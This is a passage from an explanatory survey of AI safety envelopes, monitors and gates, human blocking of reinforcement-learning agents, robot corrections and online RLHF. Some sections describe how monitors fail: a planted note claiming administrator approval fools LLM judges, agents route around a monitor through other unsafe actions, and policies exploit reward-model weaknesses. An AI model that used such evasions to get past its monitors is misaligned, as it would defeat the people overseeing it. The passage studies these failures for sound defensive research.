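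In one test, Wang and colleagues gave an agent that controls a robot hazardous instructions, such as pouring water onto a laptop. The agent carried out up to 79% of them without rules, depending on the type of hazard, and none with rules. Its success on safe tasks fell only from 59% to 54%. But the researchers had written the rules from descriptions of the hazards in the test, so the result is little evidence of how well rules would stop hazards that nobody has described. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules from a few examples, they caught 71% of the hazards in new cases. Some rules were too strict. In one category of risky code, the rules flagged 24 programs, all of which the researchers judged harmless. People write AgentSpec's rules or approve the ones that a model drafts, and they have to notice for themselves when a rule needs revising.

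In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) added a layer of software outside a robot's agent that checks each action beforehand, monitors it in progress, and can interrupt it and return the robot to a safe state. In 1,000 simulated trials, this layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions. When conditions drifted during a task, robots without the layer always carried on unsafely, while robots with it did so 22.2% of the time. The rival systems they tested were equally effective at checking actions in advance, so the advantage came from monitoring actions in progress. The limits depend on a profile of the environment and can be stricter in a workspace shared with people than in a simulation. During operation, a person can override the robot at any point but does not rewrite the limits.

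*Agent Gym* (Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google Cloud framework for business agents that leaves the agent unchanged and corrects its output with a separate set of rules, which people can revise. When a business expert spots a mistake, they describe it in ordinary language. Software then proposes a rule, checks that it is valid and works out which other cases it would affect. The rule takes effect only after the expert approves it. Changes to the core rules need the agreement of several people, so that one person cannot rewrite them without others knowing. This division of labour is close to what Manheim had in mind. However, the working example, which processes invoices, demonstrates only a way of revising rules and does not show that the revised rules prevent harm.

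Uber has put something closer to a dynamic safety envelope into production. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for agents that deal with customers. It relies on a written list of the kinds of request each agent should handle. A language model compares every request with the list before it reaches the agent, and checks every answer before it reaches the customer, typically in about a tenth of a second. At first the filter observes live traffic without blocking anything, so that the team can add legitimate requests missing from the list. Later revisions draw on live traffic, simulated attacks and feedback from use. The people responsible for each agent decide whether its filter should also refuse harmless requests that fall outside the agent's job.

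The tests suggest that revision is worth the effort. With the first version of the list, the filter let through 9.9% of the messages it should have blocked. Pal and colleagues studied its mistakes and reworded the list once, which reduced the figure to 4.7%, while the filter still blocked just under 4% of legitimate messages. They also tried listing what the agent should refuse, and that filter let through 49%. It caught most attacks but could not recognise ordinary requests that were outside the agent's job. This supports the usual practice of putting only known safe behaviour inside an envelope. The filter checks requests and final answers, but not what the agent does in between.

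### Limits that software revises

Other researchers have automated the revision itself. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose adding, deleting, rewriting, splitting or merging formal rules after the agent makes mistakes. A conventional program then rejects any set in which one rule allows an action that another blocks. For example, if one rule blocks sending confidential data outside the company and another allows any email sent for an audit, the program would reject the pair because they conflict over a confidential email to an outside auditor. The program also counts how many earlier correct decisions a change would make wrong, and the search favours changes that fix new failures without undoing earlier successes.

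Passing these checks does not make a rule a good one. Nguyen and colleagues therefore activate a rule only once enough labelled cases support it, rather than when a person approves it, and deactivate it if later cases contradict it. On three benchmarks, their method did better than the other guardrails on the actions that its active rules covered, and it still did better when some of the feedback was wrong. One weakness is that the method relies on a language model to convert each action into a standard form first. If the model misreads the action, the program will apply even a good rule to an incorrect description.

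*SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and revises the limits after every task. It leaves the agent's own model unchanged and adapts the harness and the guard around it. The harness here means the agent's safety instructions, stored experience, procedures and permissions. The guard is a smaller model that judges whether an action is risky. Software updates the harness after each task and retrains the guard much less often, in this experiment after 512 tasks. Training penalises the guard twice as heavily for passing an unsafe action as for blocking a safe one. The table gives the results over 1,024 tasks.

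| Protection | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% | 22.7% |
| Harness and guard, both fixed | 28.4% | 43.8% |
| Harness revised after each task, guard fixed | 18.0% | 75.2% |
| Harness revised and guard retrained | 14.0% | 76.1% |

Most of the improvement over fixed protection came from the quick revisions to the harness. Unsafe outcomes fell while the agent completed more tasks, so the system did not become safer merely by refusing to act. No person revised the limits, but after each task the system received feedback from the benchmark on whether the outcome had been safe. Outside a benchmark, automating the revisions saves people from writing rules, but someone still has to judge whether the outcomes were safe.

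### Which limits a monitor can enforce

Some rules are impossible for any monitor to enforce, no matter who revises them. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) analysed gates, which check each action an agent proposes and either allow or block it. If the actions are irreversible and the gate must never interfere with an agent that is obeying the rules, it can enforce only *safety properties*. These are rules for which every violation happens at a definite moment and cannot be remedied afterwards.

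A daily limit on payments is a safety property. Suppose an agent may send each recipient up to $500 a day and has already sent one of them $450. The gate can allow another $50 but block a payment of $100, which would break the rule. By contrast, the rule "every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation" has no definite moment of failure, because the confirmation could still come. The gate cannot take back a payment that is never confirmed, and blocking payments in advance would also stop those that would have been confirmed. A reviewer could replace this rule with one that a gate can enforce, such as a ban on new payments while an earlier one remains unconfirmed.

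Ray also considered whether software can check a set of rules before anyone uses it. For example, a reviewer might want to know whether a new rule can ever take effect. Ray proved that no program can always answer this if the rules may use two counters that go down as well as up. A program can always answer it for simpler rules, including spending limits and "send nothing after the user revokes access".

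The proof about safety properties assumes that the gate can determine whether an action breaks the rule. This is easy for a limit on a sum of money but much harder for a rule against emailing personal data to strangers, where a fallible model has to judge what counts as personal. If the model already makes the best possible use of its information, it can miss fewer violations only by blocking more legitimate actions. The chance of missing at least one violation also grows with the number of attempts. If the model misses 5% of violations and an agent attempts 20 of them, the chance that at least one gets through is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%, assuming the errors are independent.

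Ray set 23 judges a target of missing no more than 5% of violations, and the procedure for guaranteeing that target made every judge block everything. This was partly because the test contained only 35 violations, too few to support a finer threshold. Attackers can also insert a short note claiming an administrator's approval into the text that a judge reads. Such a note raised the share of missed violations by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges tested.

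Ray's theory covers gates that allow, block or replace an action under fixed rules, so it doesn't cover people revising the limits. Passing a blocked action to a person fits the theory only if that person never approves anything that breaks the rules, so Ray's proofs don't cover a reviewer who is tired or mistaken.

Blocking an action can also change what the agent does next. Ray ran an agent through 949 tasks in which attackers tried to mislead it. Without a gate, 45 attacks succeeded. A strict gate reduced that to 4, but it also blocked 78% of the agent's tool calls and lowered the share of tasks the agent completed from 25% to 18%. In a matched comparison of 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. The gate prevented many attacks but seems to have enabled a few others.

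Dantas and colleagues describe a more extreme case, from a single study of agents that handle transactions. A monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Ray proved that records of an agent working without a gate are not, in general, enough to determine how it will respond to one. A reviewer who tightens a limit in the envelope therefore has to watch the agent again under the new limit to find out whether it has become safer.

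## A person blocks a game-playing agent's catastrophic actions

A safety envelope usually requires someone to state a rule in words or numbers, which is hard when people can recognise a dangerous action but cannot define one. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested a way around this problem on agents that were learning to play Atari games. A person watched an agent and blocked its worst actions. The researchers then trained a classifier, the *blocker*, to imitate the person's decisions and take over the blocking.

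The agents learned by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives rewards or penalties, and learns to do more of what earns rewards. An agent with no prior knowledge cannot learn to avoid a disastrous action until it has tried that action or a similar one. Saunders and colleagues wanted agents to learn without a single catastrophe, even at the start of training. They defined a catastrophe as any action that the overseer would find unacceptable in all circumstances. For example, a car that is learning to drive may go too slowly, but it must never hit a pedestrian.

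They considered two other approaches and thought neither was enough. An agent can make its mistakes harmlessly in a simulation, but nobody can simulate people accurately enough for many tasks, and safety matters most in tasks that involve people. An agent that copies human demonstrations starts out safer, but it may learn dangerous actions when it continues training by trial and error.

### How the blocking worked

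Before each action, the overseer saw the current screen and the action the agent had chosen. If the action was catastrophic, the overseer sent a safe one to the game instead, and the agent received a penalty in place of its normal reward. The game ran slowly enough for a person to do this on every frame. Two of the researchers acted as overseer for about the first 4.5 hours of training. The computer recorded each frame, the proposed action and whether the overseer had blocked it.

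The researchers then paused the game and trained the blocker, a neural network, to predict from the screen and the proposed action whether a person would step in. The blocker scores each action and stops any that scores above a threshold. Missing a catastrophe is much worse than stopping a harmless action, so the threshold can start very low, where the blocker interferes constantly, and rise only until the agent can learn the game. The game then ran at full speed for 12 to 24 hours with the blocker in the overseer's place.

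The blocker learns a safety envelope from examples and can then guard other agents. The Pong blocker learned from one agent but stopped every catastrophe by agents with other network designs and another learning method. It also stopped an agent that the researchers had previously rewarded for causing catastrophes. The disadvantage is that people cannot read the rule inside a neural network as they can read a written limit, such as a maximum number of bans per hour.

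### Three games

Nothing in an Atari game is a real catastrophe, so the researchers declared one outcome in each game to be off limits.

| Game | Catastrophe | What replaced a blocked action | Result with the blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | A move upwards | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | The same action without the shot | No catastrophes |
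| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1, mainly by touching the Coyote | Another choice by the agent | 0.0001 deaths per frame, down from 0.005 without oversight |

Agents with no oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The blocked agents still learned to play Pong and Space Invaders well, and scored better than agents that were penalised but not blocked. In Road Runner, the interval between deaths grew from about 200 frames to about 10,000, which still falls well short of the aim of no catastrophes.

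The Road Runner agent eventually found situations that an early version of the blocker had not learned to recognise. Saunders and colleagues found mistakes in the labels of the 20,000 frames they had used to train that blocker, spent 20 minutes correcting them, and retrained it. The average death rate fell by 95%, from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. Better labels do not prevent distribution shift, though, so they suggest bringing the person back for further periods of blocking, which would be a form of iterated human feedback.

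The three catastrophes were also easier to prevent because, in each case, a different action at the last moment is enough to avoid the harm. The researchers call such catastrophes "locally avoidable". Losing a point in Pong is not locally avoidable in this sense, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames before the ball passes the paddle. An overseer would have to be good at Pong to prevent lost points, whereas these overseers only had to notice that the paddle was getting too low. Driving involves both dangers that a last-moment action can avoid and dangers that require earlier action.

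### Why a penalty was not enough

It might seem simpler to punish catastrophes heavily and let the agent learn to avoid them. The researchers tried this with a comparison agent. A person blocked its catastrophic actions during the first hours, as before, but afterwards it received only penalties and nothing stopped it. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the most the agent could earn in a whole game, so a catastrophe could never pay off. The agent caused far fewer catastrophes than one with no oversight, but it never stopped causing them. (The test was weaker in Space Invaders, where the learning method capped every reward and penalty at one point.)

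The researchers traced the problem in Pong to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses earlier learning as it trains on new data. Once the agent stays away from the bottom of the screen, its recent experience no longer includes any penalties for going there. Training continues to adjust the same network for other purposes, and the probability of the forbidden move can rise. Eventually the agent makes the move, is penalised and learns again to avoid it. In an agent that had already mastered Pong, the probability of the forbidden move ranged from one in a billion to three in ten.

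Another possible explanation was that the agent, which chose its moves partly at random, occasionally made an unlucky choice. To separate the two explanations, the researchers counted how many catastrophes agents attempted per game while playing under the blocker, with and without randomness and with learning on or off.

| How the agent chose its moves | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
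| At random, according to its probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable move | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness did not help while the agent was still learning. Switching off learning reduced the attempts with or without randomness, and ended them when the randomness was also removed. This is good evidence that forgetting caused the attempts, at least in Pong. An agent that keeps learning therefore needs its blocker permanently. The trained Pong agent still attempted a catastrophe about once every 100,000 frames, so a blocker that missed 1% of attempts would let about ten through in 100 million frames.

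### What each example costs

The human work ends when the blocker has enough examples, so Saunders and colleagues could estimate how much of it a task would need. Let $t$ be the average time a person takes to judge one observation, which here means one frame and the agent's proposed action. If the person judges $N_{\text{all}}$ observations, the total time is

$$C = t \times N_{\text{all}}$$

Most of these observations are harmless. The blocker needs some number of catastrophic examples, $N_{\text{cat}}$, and the person has to sit through all the harmless frames in between. If there are $\rho$ observations for every catastrophic one, then $N_{\text{all}} = \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$, and

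$$C = t \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

In Pong, the overseer took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was catastrophic, and the blocker learned from 120 catastrophic examples. The overseer's total time was therefore 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. The blocker needed only 120 examples because "too close to the bottom" is a simple idea. Catastrophic observations were relatively frequent because the agent was a beginner and kept trying to move to the bottom of the screen.

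After about 200,000 frames the agent had learned to stay away, and the ratio rose to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that was already this careful, perhaps because it had trained in a similar game, they might still have wanted a blocker, since nobody could be sure that the agent's caution would carry over. The overseer would then have needed 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 seconds, or about 110 days of continuous work, to teach the blocker the same simple idea. In eight-hour shifts it would have taken about 330 days.

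So the safer the agent is, the longer a person must watch it to collect training data for the blocker. Each catastrophic example took a little over two minutes of watching with the beginner and would take 22 hours with the careful agent. Even at the researchers' estimated human limit of about a tenth of a second per judgement, the careful agent would require two weeks of uninterrupted attention. Better learning methods can make the problem worse, because an agent that learns quickly soon stops making the mistakes needed to train the blocker. The same arithmetic applies when people review a deployed system that rarely makes serious errors.

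Blocking can make examples scarce. In Space Invaders the agent starts on the left of the screen. After the overseer had repeatedly stopped it from shooting the left-hand barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier, where it received no penalties. For many games in a row it never went under the other two barriers, so the overseer had no chance to block it from shooting them. The researchers estimated that it would take 70 hours to collect enough examples this way. They avoided the delay by starting some games with the agent in the centre or on the right.

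Other games would have taken too long for a person to oversee. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of many rooms, the agent can die by walking off a ledge. Agents of the time might have needed 100 million frames to find every room with a ledge. At 0.8 seconds per frame, a person would have had to watch for two and a half years.

The formula assumes that the person judges everything, and most of the researchers' proposed remedies relax this assumption or lower the ratio. Software could call the person only when the agent approaches unfamiliar territory, but it would have to recognise every new kind of danger, which is much the same problem that the blocker was meant to solve. Where the task can wait, the software could instead hold back any action that seems new until a person has judged it, much as an approval prompt does in a coding agent. Another approach uses an agent that seeks out catastrophes,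 so that the overseer sees many in a short time. These catastrophes do no real harm in a game, but outside a simulation every attempt is dangerous if the overseer is slow.

### Looking further ahead

Saunders and colleagues hoped that agents could learn to avoid catastrophes by predicting the results of their actions, much as a chemist can learn to avoid a toxic substance without being poisoned by it. In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) built an agent that makes such predictions. The agent learns a model of how its surroundings respond to its actions. Before each real action, it uses the model to predict the next several steps, and the blocker checks every predicted state. If any looks too dangerous, a planning program takes over and searches for a safe action.

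The advantage of looking ahead is clearest in a simulated task in which a puck has to reach a target without entering a forbidden area. One version of the puck can stop in a single step. Another brakes so weakly that it needs 13 steps to stop from full speed, so a blocker that considers only the next step will intervene too late. In tests, the 2017 method protected the puck with strong brakes but failed to prevent catastrophes with the weak-braking puck and in three other tasks, which involved a robot arm and a four-legged walker. With the new method, there were almost no catastrophes with either puck and fewer than with the 2017 method in the other tasks. The two methods also differed in how they gave penalties and explored, so looking ahead may not account for the whole improvement. The new method also needs someone who understands the task to choose how far ahead it must predict.

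The human work took only about three hours for the puck and arm tasks and five for the walker. Each judgement took about a tenth of a second, because the person just had to recognise contact with an obstacle. To keep catastrophes frequent, Xu and colleagues withheld the penalties during this stage, so that the agent would not learn to avoid obstacles, and sometimes started it right next to one. Both measures lower $\rho$ in the labour formula. They are harmless in a simulation, but starting a real car close to pedestrians to collect examples would be dangerous. For real systems, the researchers suggest using records of past accidents instead.

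### Robots trained on live corrections

Blocking an action shows the agent that its choice was wrong. If the person takes over the controls, the agent also gets a demonstration of what to do instead. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) used such corrections to train real robot arms on tasks such as assembling a computer motherboard, flipping an object in a pan and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. They collected 20 to 30 demonstrations per task. The robot then practised for one to two and a half hours while a person stood ready to take over with a hand controller.

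The robots succeeded almost every time on nearly all the tasks. Their success rate was on average about twice that of robots that only imitated the same amount of human data, and they worked 1.8 times as fast. People were there mainly to improve the robots' skill. To keep the practice safe, Luo and colleagues relied on a separate low-level controller that limited how the arm could move, whatever the policy chose. Combining this fixed limit with live human feedback made a person's slow reaction less dangerous.

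Researchers have since reduced the human share of the work. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) introduced a new way of learning from corrections that raised average success on five real tasks from 58.0% to 82.5%. It also cut average training time from 81 to 63 minutes and the share of steps under human control from 47% to 32%. These averages suggest that a person steered for about 20 minutes per task instead of 38. *UniIntervene* (2026) had software make some of the interventions, as the blocker did in 2017. This cut human interventions by 57% compared with Luo's method and raised average success by 8.6%.

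People's corrections are not always good. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised simulated robots on three tasks. They tended to step in when the robot had stopped making progress, and only 52% to 70% of their corrections, depending on the case, were better than what the robot was about to do. A system that treats every correction as right will therefore learn many wrong answers. *π*0.6* (2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, adds that taking over disrupts the task and that even experts cannot correct subtle faults such as slowness. It concludes that corrections mostly help with large mistakes.

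Supervision becomes harder to organise when many robots learn at once. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning While Deploying*, trained one shared policy on 16 two-armed robots that restocked shelves, made tea and cocktails, and packed shoes. The long tasks typically took three to five minutes each. Operators had already spent about 337 hours demonstrating the tasks and 188 hours guiding robots through likely failures. In the final stage, the robots worked for four hours while people stepped in when necessary. The scores below run from 0 to 1.

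| Training method | All eight tasks | Four long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Demonstrations, then imitation of live corrections | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Reinforcement learning on stored data | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| The same, continued while the robots worked | 0.95 | 0.91 |

Continuing to learn during use clearly helped, but the corrections were not the only cause, because the robots in the last row also learned from their own successes and failures. Imitating corrections helped much less on the long tasks, and on tea-making it scored slightly worse than demonstrations alone. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not explicitly address safety, so the scores measure only how well the robots did their tasks.

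*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) comes closest to showing the limits of live correction. On five tasks, such as folding T-shirts and packing phones, corrections raised average success from 36.3% to 81.0%. In the 978 successful phone-packing runs that the researchers kept for training, people controlled the robot 58% of the time. Runs usually took two to three minutes, so people must have spent roughly 19 to 29 hours steering. On a stool-assembly task, success dropped from 80% to 63% when the researchers went from 8 robots to 16. One possible reason they give is that people could not monitor and correct so many robots properly.

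The average of 81% is also very close to the success rate of about 80.6% that people achieved when they operated the robots themselves. This may be a coincidence, but a robot that learns by imitating people's corrections has little chance of becoming much better than they are. The researchers then stopped correcting the robots and let them learn from their own successful runs, with extra practice on the parts where other runs had failed. Average success rose to 97.3%.

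People still had to judge whether each run had succeeded, watch for safety and reset the scene. In one session, 96 robots completed 9,834 runs in just under seven hours of work, and each run needed only a single verdict of success or failure. Giving one verdict per run is far less work than steering the robot, but it requires letting the robot fail. A badly packed phone box does no lasting harm, whereas Saunders and colleagues wanted a method for tasks where even the first failure would be unacceptable.

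## Preference labels collected once or repeatedly: experiments with language models

A person can judge each of a robot's runs because a run takes minutes, but a language model can write many answers at once in seconds, too many for people to judge. Sun (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs*, describes an ideal form of RLHF in which a person rates every answer and the model learns from each rating, but calls this usually infeasible because keeping people in the loop costs too much. Developers therefore collect a fixed set of preference labels and train on that. Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF*, describe the same practice, in which raters label batches of answers in advance and a reward model trained on their labels replaces the raters during later training.

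Sun's claim is convincing about judging every answer, but it has little bearing on judging a small sample repeatedly, as the Atari raters did. Developers who can collect only a limited number of labels can gather them all at the start or a few at a time as the model changes.

### The labels describe an older model

A fixed set of labels covers answers that an earlier or different model wrote, which can be far from what a given model would write. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) compared answers from a public preference dataset with answers that several models wrote themselves, using 2,000 of the dataset's prompts. The models gave their own answers the higher probability in 84.3% to 96.5% of comparisons, depending on the model.

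The mismatch matters more for long answers. A language model writes one piece of text at a time, and each choice depends on the text so far. Suppose a model has learned by imitating good answers, and makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ at each step when the text resembles its training data. A mistake produces unfamiliar text, which makes further mistakes more likely. Sun cites a theorem that the expected number of mistakes over $T$ steps can then grow as $T^2\epsilon$. If an expert also corrects the model on text it wrote itself, the number grows only as $T\epsilon$. For an answer of 500 steps and a mistake rate of one in 10,000, the first formula gives 25 expected mistakes and the second gives 0.05. These are worst cases and leave out a constant, but they show why feedback on a model's own output is more useful.

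Sun points out that RLHF avoids part of this problem. A reward model can score any text, so the policy can train on its own answers even though no person has labelled them. However, the reward model has learned only from the older answers. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that the reward model's high scores can fail to match human preferences, because the first model's answers mostly deserved low scores. Training pushes the policy towards those high scores.

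### Coverage

Labels are most useful if the labelled answers include the kinds that a better policy would give, which researchers call *coverage*. Suppose the starting model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a particularly good answer to a question. If raters compare 200 pairs of its answers, the chance that they see the good one is $1 - 0.999^{400}$, or about 33%. Developers often collect only one pair per question, which lowers the chance to 0.2%.

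Now suppose that training on other labels raises the probability of the good answer to 1 in 50. If raters judge 200 new pairs from the improved model, the chance that they see it at least once is over 99.9%. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) generalises this. If each batch of labels is large enough, every update produces a policy whose answers cover the target better, so the next update has a smaller error.

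Coverage also matters for bad answers. During training, a policy may find a style that the reward model scores too highly, such as confident padding. If the starting model never wrote that way, no label records that people dislike it.

Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, measure coverage with a coefficient, $C$. It compares, in the worst case, a preference model's error on the best policy's answers with its error on the labelled answers. They prove that, with $n$ labels, the trained policy falls short of the best one by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt{C/n}$. If $C$ is 100 times larger, developers need 100 times as many labels for the same guarantee.

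The coefficient is probably enormous for language models. Ye and colleagues point to a training run at Anthropic that made the average answer more than $e^{25}$ (about 70 billion) times as probable as under the starting model. The ratio can get this large because small changes multiply over a long text. If an answer has 200 pieces and training makes each one 13.3% more probable, the whole answer becomes about 70 billion times as probable.

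The usual measure of this distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Researchers take answers from one model, calculate how many times more probable each is under that model than under the other, and average the natural logarithms of these ratios. The divergence would be about 25 for the Anthropic run. Ye and colleagues measured 456.4 between two of Google's Gemma models, a larger one that wrote the answers and a smaller one that was to learn from them. Developers who use labelled answers from another model may therefore get very little coverage.

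### Four ways to spend 200,000 labels

In March 2026, Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind carried out the most direct comparison. They started with a Gemma model of about nine billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) that had already learned from example answers but not from preferences. They had 200,000 different prompts for training, on subjects such as writing, coding, mathematics and science, and used each for one choice between two answers.

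| Procedure | Who writes the answers | When the models change | Which two answers the rater compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | Once, after all the labels are in | Two random answers |
| Periodic | The latest retrained model | Every 25,600 labels, from scratch | Two random answers |
| Online | The current model | After every 64 labels | Two at random out of 16 |
| Information-directed | The current model | After every 64 labels | The two out of 16 whose comparison is most uncertain |

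The last procedure needs an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty. To get one, the researchers attached 100 small networks to the reward model, each with different random starting values. Together, the networks added less than 5% to its size. Each network predicts the probability that a rater will choose one answer over the other. If three of them predict 90%, 50% and 10%, the labels so far don't establish which answer raters prefer, and a new label will be very informative. If all three predict about 50%, the answers are probably equally good. The procedure picks the pair of answers for which the predictions vary most.

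One prompt asked whether a remark about drinking water was positive or negative in tone. The answers "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." were the least informative pair, and a rater's choice between them would reveal at most a preference in wording. The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

The information-directed procedure needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate that the offline procedure reached with 200,000. The models had changed only about 300 times by then. The win rate is the average probability, over 1,000 new prompts, that the rater prefers the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

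They also illustrate the difference with an arithmetic problem, chosen as an extreme case. If someone had walked at 14 km/h instead of 10, they would have gone 20 km further, and the problem asks how far they actually walked. The offline model made an algebra mistake, got 33.33 km and concluded that none of the options was correct. The information-directed model correctly answered 50 km.

### Keeping online training from collapsing

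Earlier online methods tended to improve a model for a while and then make it much worse, which Asghari and colleagues call "tanking". They prevented this with a small change to the signal that trains the policy. For answers A and B, the reward model predicts the probability that a rater would choose A. The signal for A is

$$P(A \succ B) - \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number that they call an "affirmative nudge". A positive signal makes the policy more likely to write A, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose the reward model gives A a 70% chance. Without the nudge, the signals are +0.2 for A and −0.2 for B, which add up to zero. With a nudge of 0.05, they become +0.25 and −0.15. Training still favours A, but on balance it now makes the model's own answers slightly more likely.

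The researchers show that the nudge works but do not explain why. One plausible reason is that lowering an answer's probability does not control which other answers become more likely, and some of those may be worse than either of the two. They also tried returning to a version from before the collapse and making smaller updates to delay it, but both worked less well than the nudge. A separate reward model was important too. Updating the policy online without one worked somewhat better than offline training but clearly worse than the full method.

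### Tenfold measured, a thousandfold projected

The tenfold saving is a measurement. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold saving, in which a million labels would do the work of a billion offline ones. To get this figure, they fitted a curve to each procedure's win rate, $w$, after $n$ labels:

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

The numbers $a$ and $b$ are fitted to the data. The projection extends the information-directed curve to five times as many labels as the experiment had, and the offline curve to 5,000 times as many. Over that range, small errors in $b$ greatly change the result. Halving the share of comparisons that the model loses takes 32 times as many labels if $b$ is 0.2, and 1,024 times as many if $b$ is 0.1. The formula also assumes that both procedures would approach a 100% win rate with enough labels. The thousandfold figure is best read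 as a sign that the advantage was still growing when the experiment ended.

Even the tenfold saving does not come from repetition alone. The information-directed procedure chooses its pairs, and both online procedures train the policy partly on the best and worst of 16 answers and use the nudge. The offline procedure does none of this. Comparing the offline and periodic procedures tests repetition more cleanly, because they follow nearly the same steps except that newer models write the later answers in the periodic one. The periodic procedure also did much better than the offline one, although it had only seven or eight rounds.

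A reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro rated the answers in place of people. It chose between answers at random according to the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so it sometimes picked the one it scored lower. The researchers argue that its preferences are more complex than anything the small model could represent, which makes the results more likely to hold for people. But unlike people, it responds at once, without fatigue, and applies the same standards throughout. It also determined the final win rates, so if it scores long answers too highly, for example, a procedure that learns sooner to produce them will look more efficient. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn one fixed judge's preferences from far fewer labels, which is encouraging for human feedback, though the result still needs to be tested with people.

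### Earlier experiments with real raters

Repeated feedback is as old as RLHF. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons throughout training, and they concluded from a test on Pong that continuing feedback stops an agent from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. They also used disagreement among several reward models to choose the most uncertain pairs of clips, much as Asghari and colleagues did later, but this made the results worse on some tasks.

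In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) applied repeated feedback to language models at Anthropic. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model and chose between two replies at each step. In some conversations they asked for help and picked the better reply. In others they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful one. About once a week, the researchers trained a new reward model and a new policy, then had the crowdworkers talk to the new policy.

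The crowdworkers preferred the models trained this way to those trained on the earlier, fixed data. The newer conversations also contained more high-quality replies, at least according to Anthropic's own reward models. The repeated procedure had produced more data as well as newer data, so the researchers also compared models trained on equal amounts of data with the same settings, and the results supported the same conclusion. This is stronger evidence about people than the Gemma experiment provides, but it doesn't show how many labels the repetition saved.

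Bai and colleagues also found a way to detect when a reward model goes out of date. They split their fixed labels in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and scored its answers with the other. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used for training gave the answers higher scores than the other did, so the policy was partly learning to suit that particular model.

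Meta adopted a similar routine for its Llama 2 models. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta began with 1.5 million existing comparisons and added about 1.4 million during training, typically in weekly rounds. So large companies could afford repeated feedback some years ago, though they could not afford to have every answer rated. *RLHF Deciphered* still calls the process "naturally expensive and time-consuming", and every round has to wait for the raters.

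### Why a fixed set of answers does worse

Researchers use "online" in two senses. In the Gemma experiment, the rater judged new answers throughout. In other work, the policy writes new answers during training, but a reward model trained on the old labels judges them and nobody collects more human labels. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studied the second kind, so its results show how much new answers help without new human judgement.

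Their offline policies learned directly from labelled pairs, without a reward model, by a method closely related to *direct preference optimization* (DPO). DPO treats the policy itself as a reward model. Let $k_A$ be the factor by which training has multiplied the probability of answer A, and $k_B$ the same for B. DPO predicts that a person will choose A with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda(\ln k_A - \ln k_B)}}$$

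where $\lambda$ is a constant that developers choose. Training adjusts the policy until these predictions fit the labels. If it has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B, and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the prediction is 53.5%. The prediction is also 53.5% if A has become half as probable and B an eighth as probable, since only the ratio between $k_A$ and $k_B$ counts. A policy can therefore fit the labels while becoming less likely to write either answer.

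Tang and colleagues used four sets of preference data, covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and votes comparing chatbots on the website Chatbot Arena. They relabelled all the data using a large preference model in place of human raters. Online and offline training then started from the same labels, and the researchers compared policies that had moved equally far from the starting model, measured by KL divergence. Both kinds of policy improved at first and then got worse, because each fitted its imperfect target too closely. The online policies reached a higher peak on all four tasks, most clearly on summarisation and helpfulness. The researchers tried many settings for the offline policies but only one for the online policies, so the comparison, if anything, favoured offline training.

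They then tested five possible explanations.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training covers more varied answers | Save all the answers from an online run, shuffle them and train offline on them | Little improvement, except on the chatbot votes |
| The answers in the fixed set are poor | Train offline on answers from the final online policy | Win rates stayed low |
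| Offline policies are worse at telling good answers from bad | Compare each policy's accuracy as a judge with the quality of its own answers | Offline policies were better judges but worse writers |
| The method of learning from pairs is at fault | Train only on the winning answers | The gap mostly remained, but disappeared on the chatbot votes |
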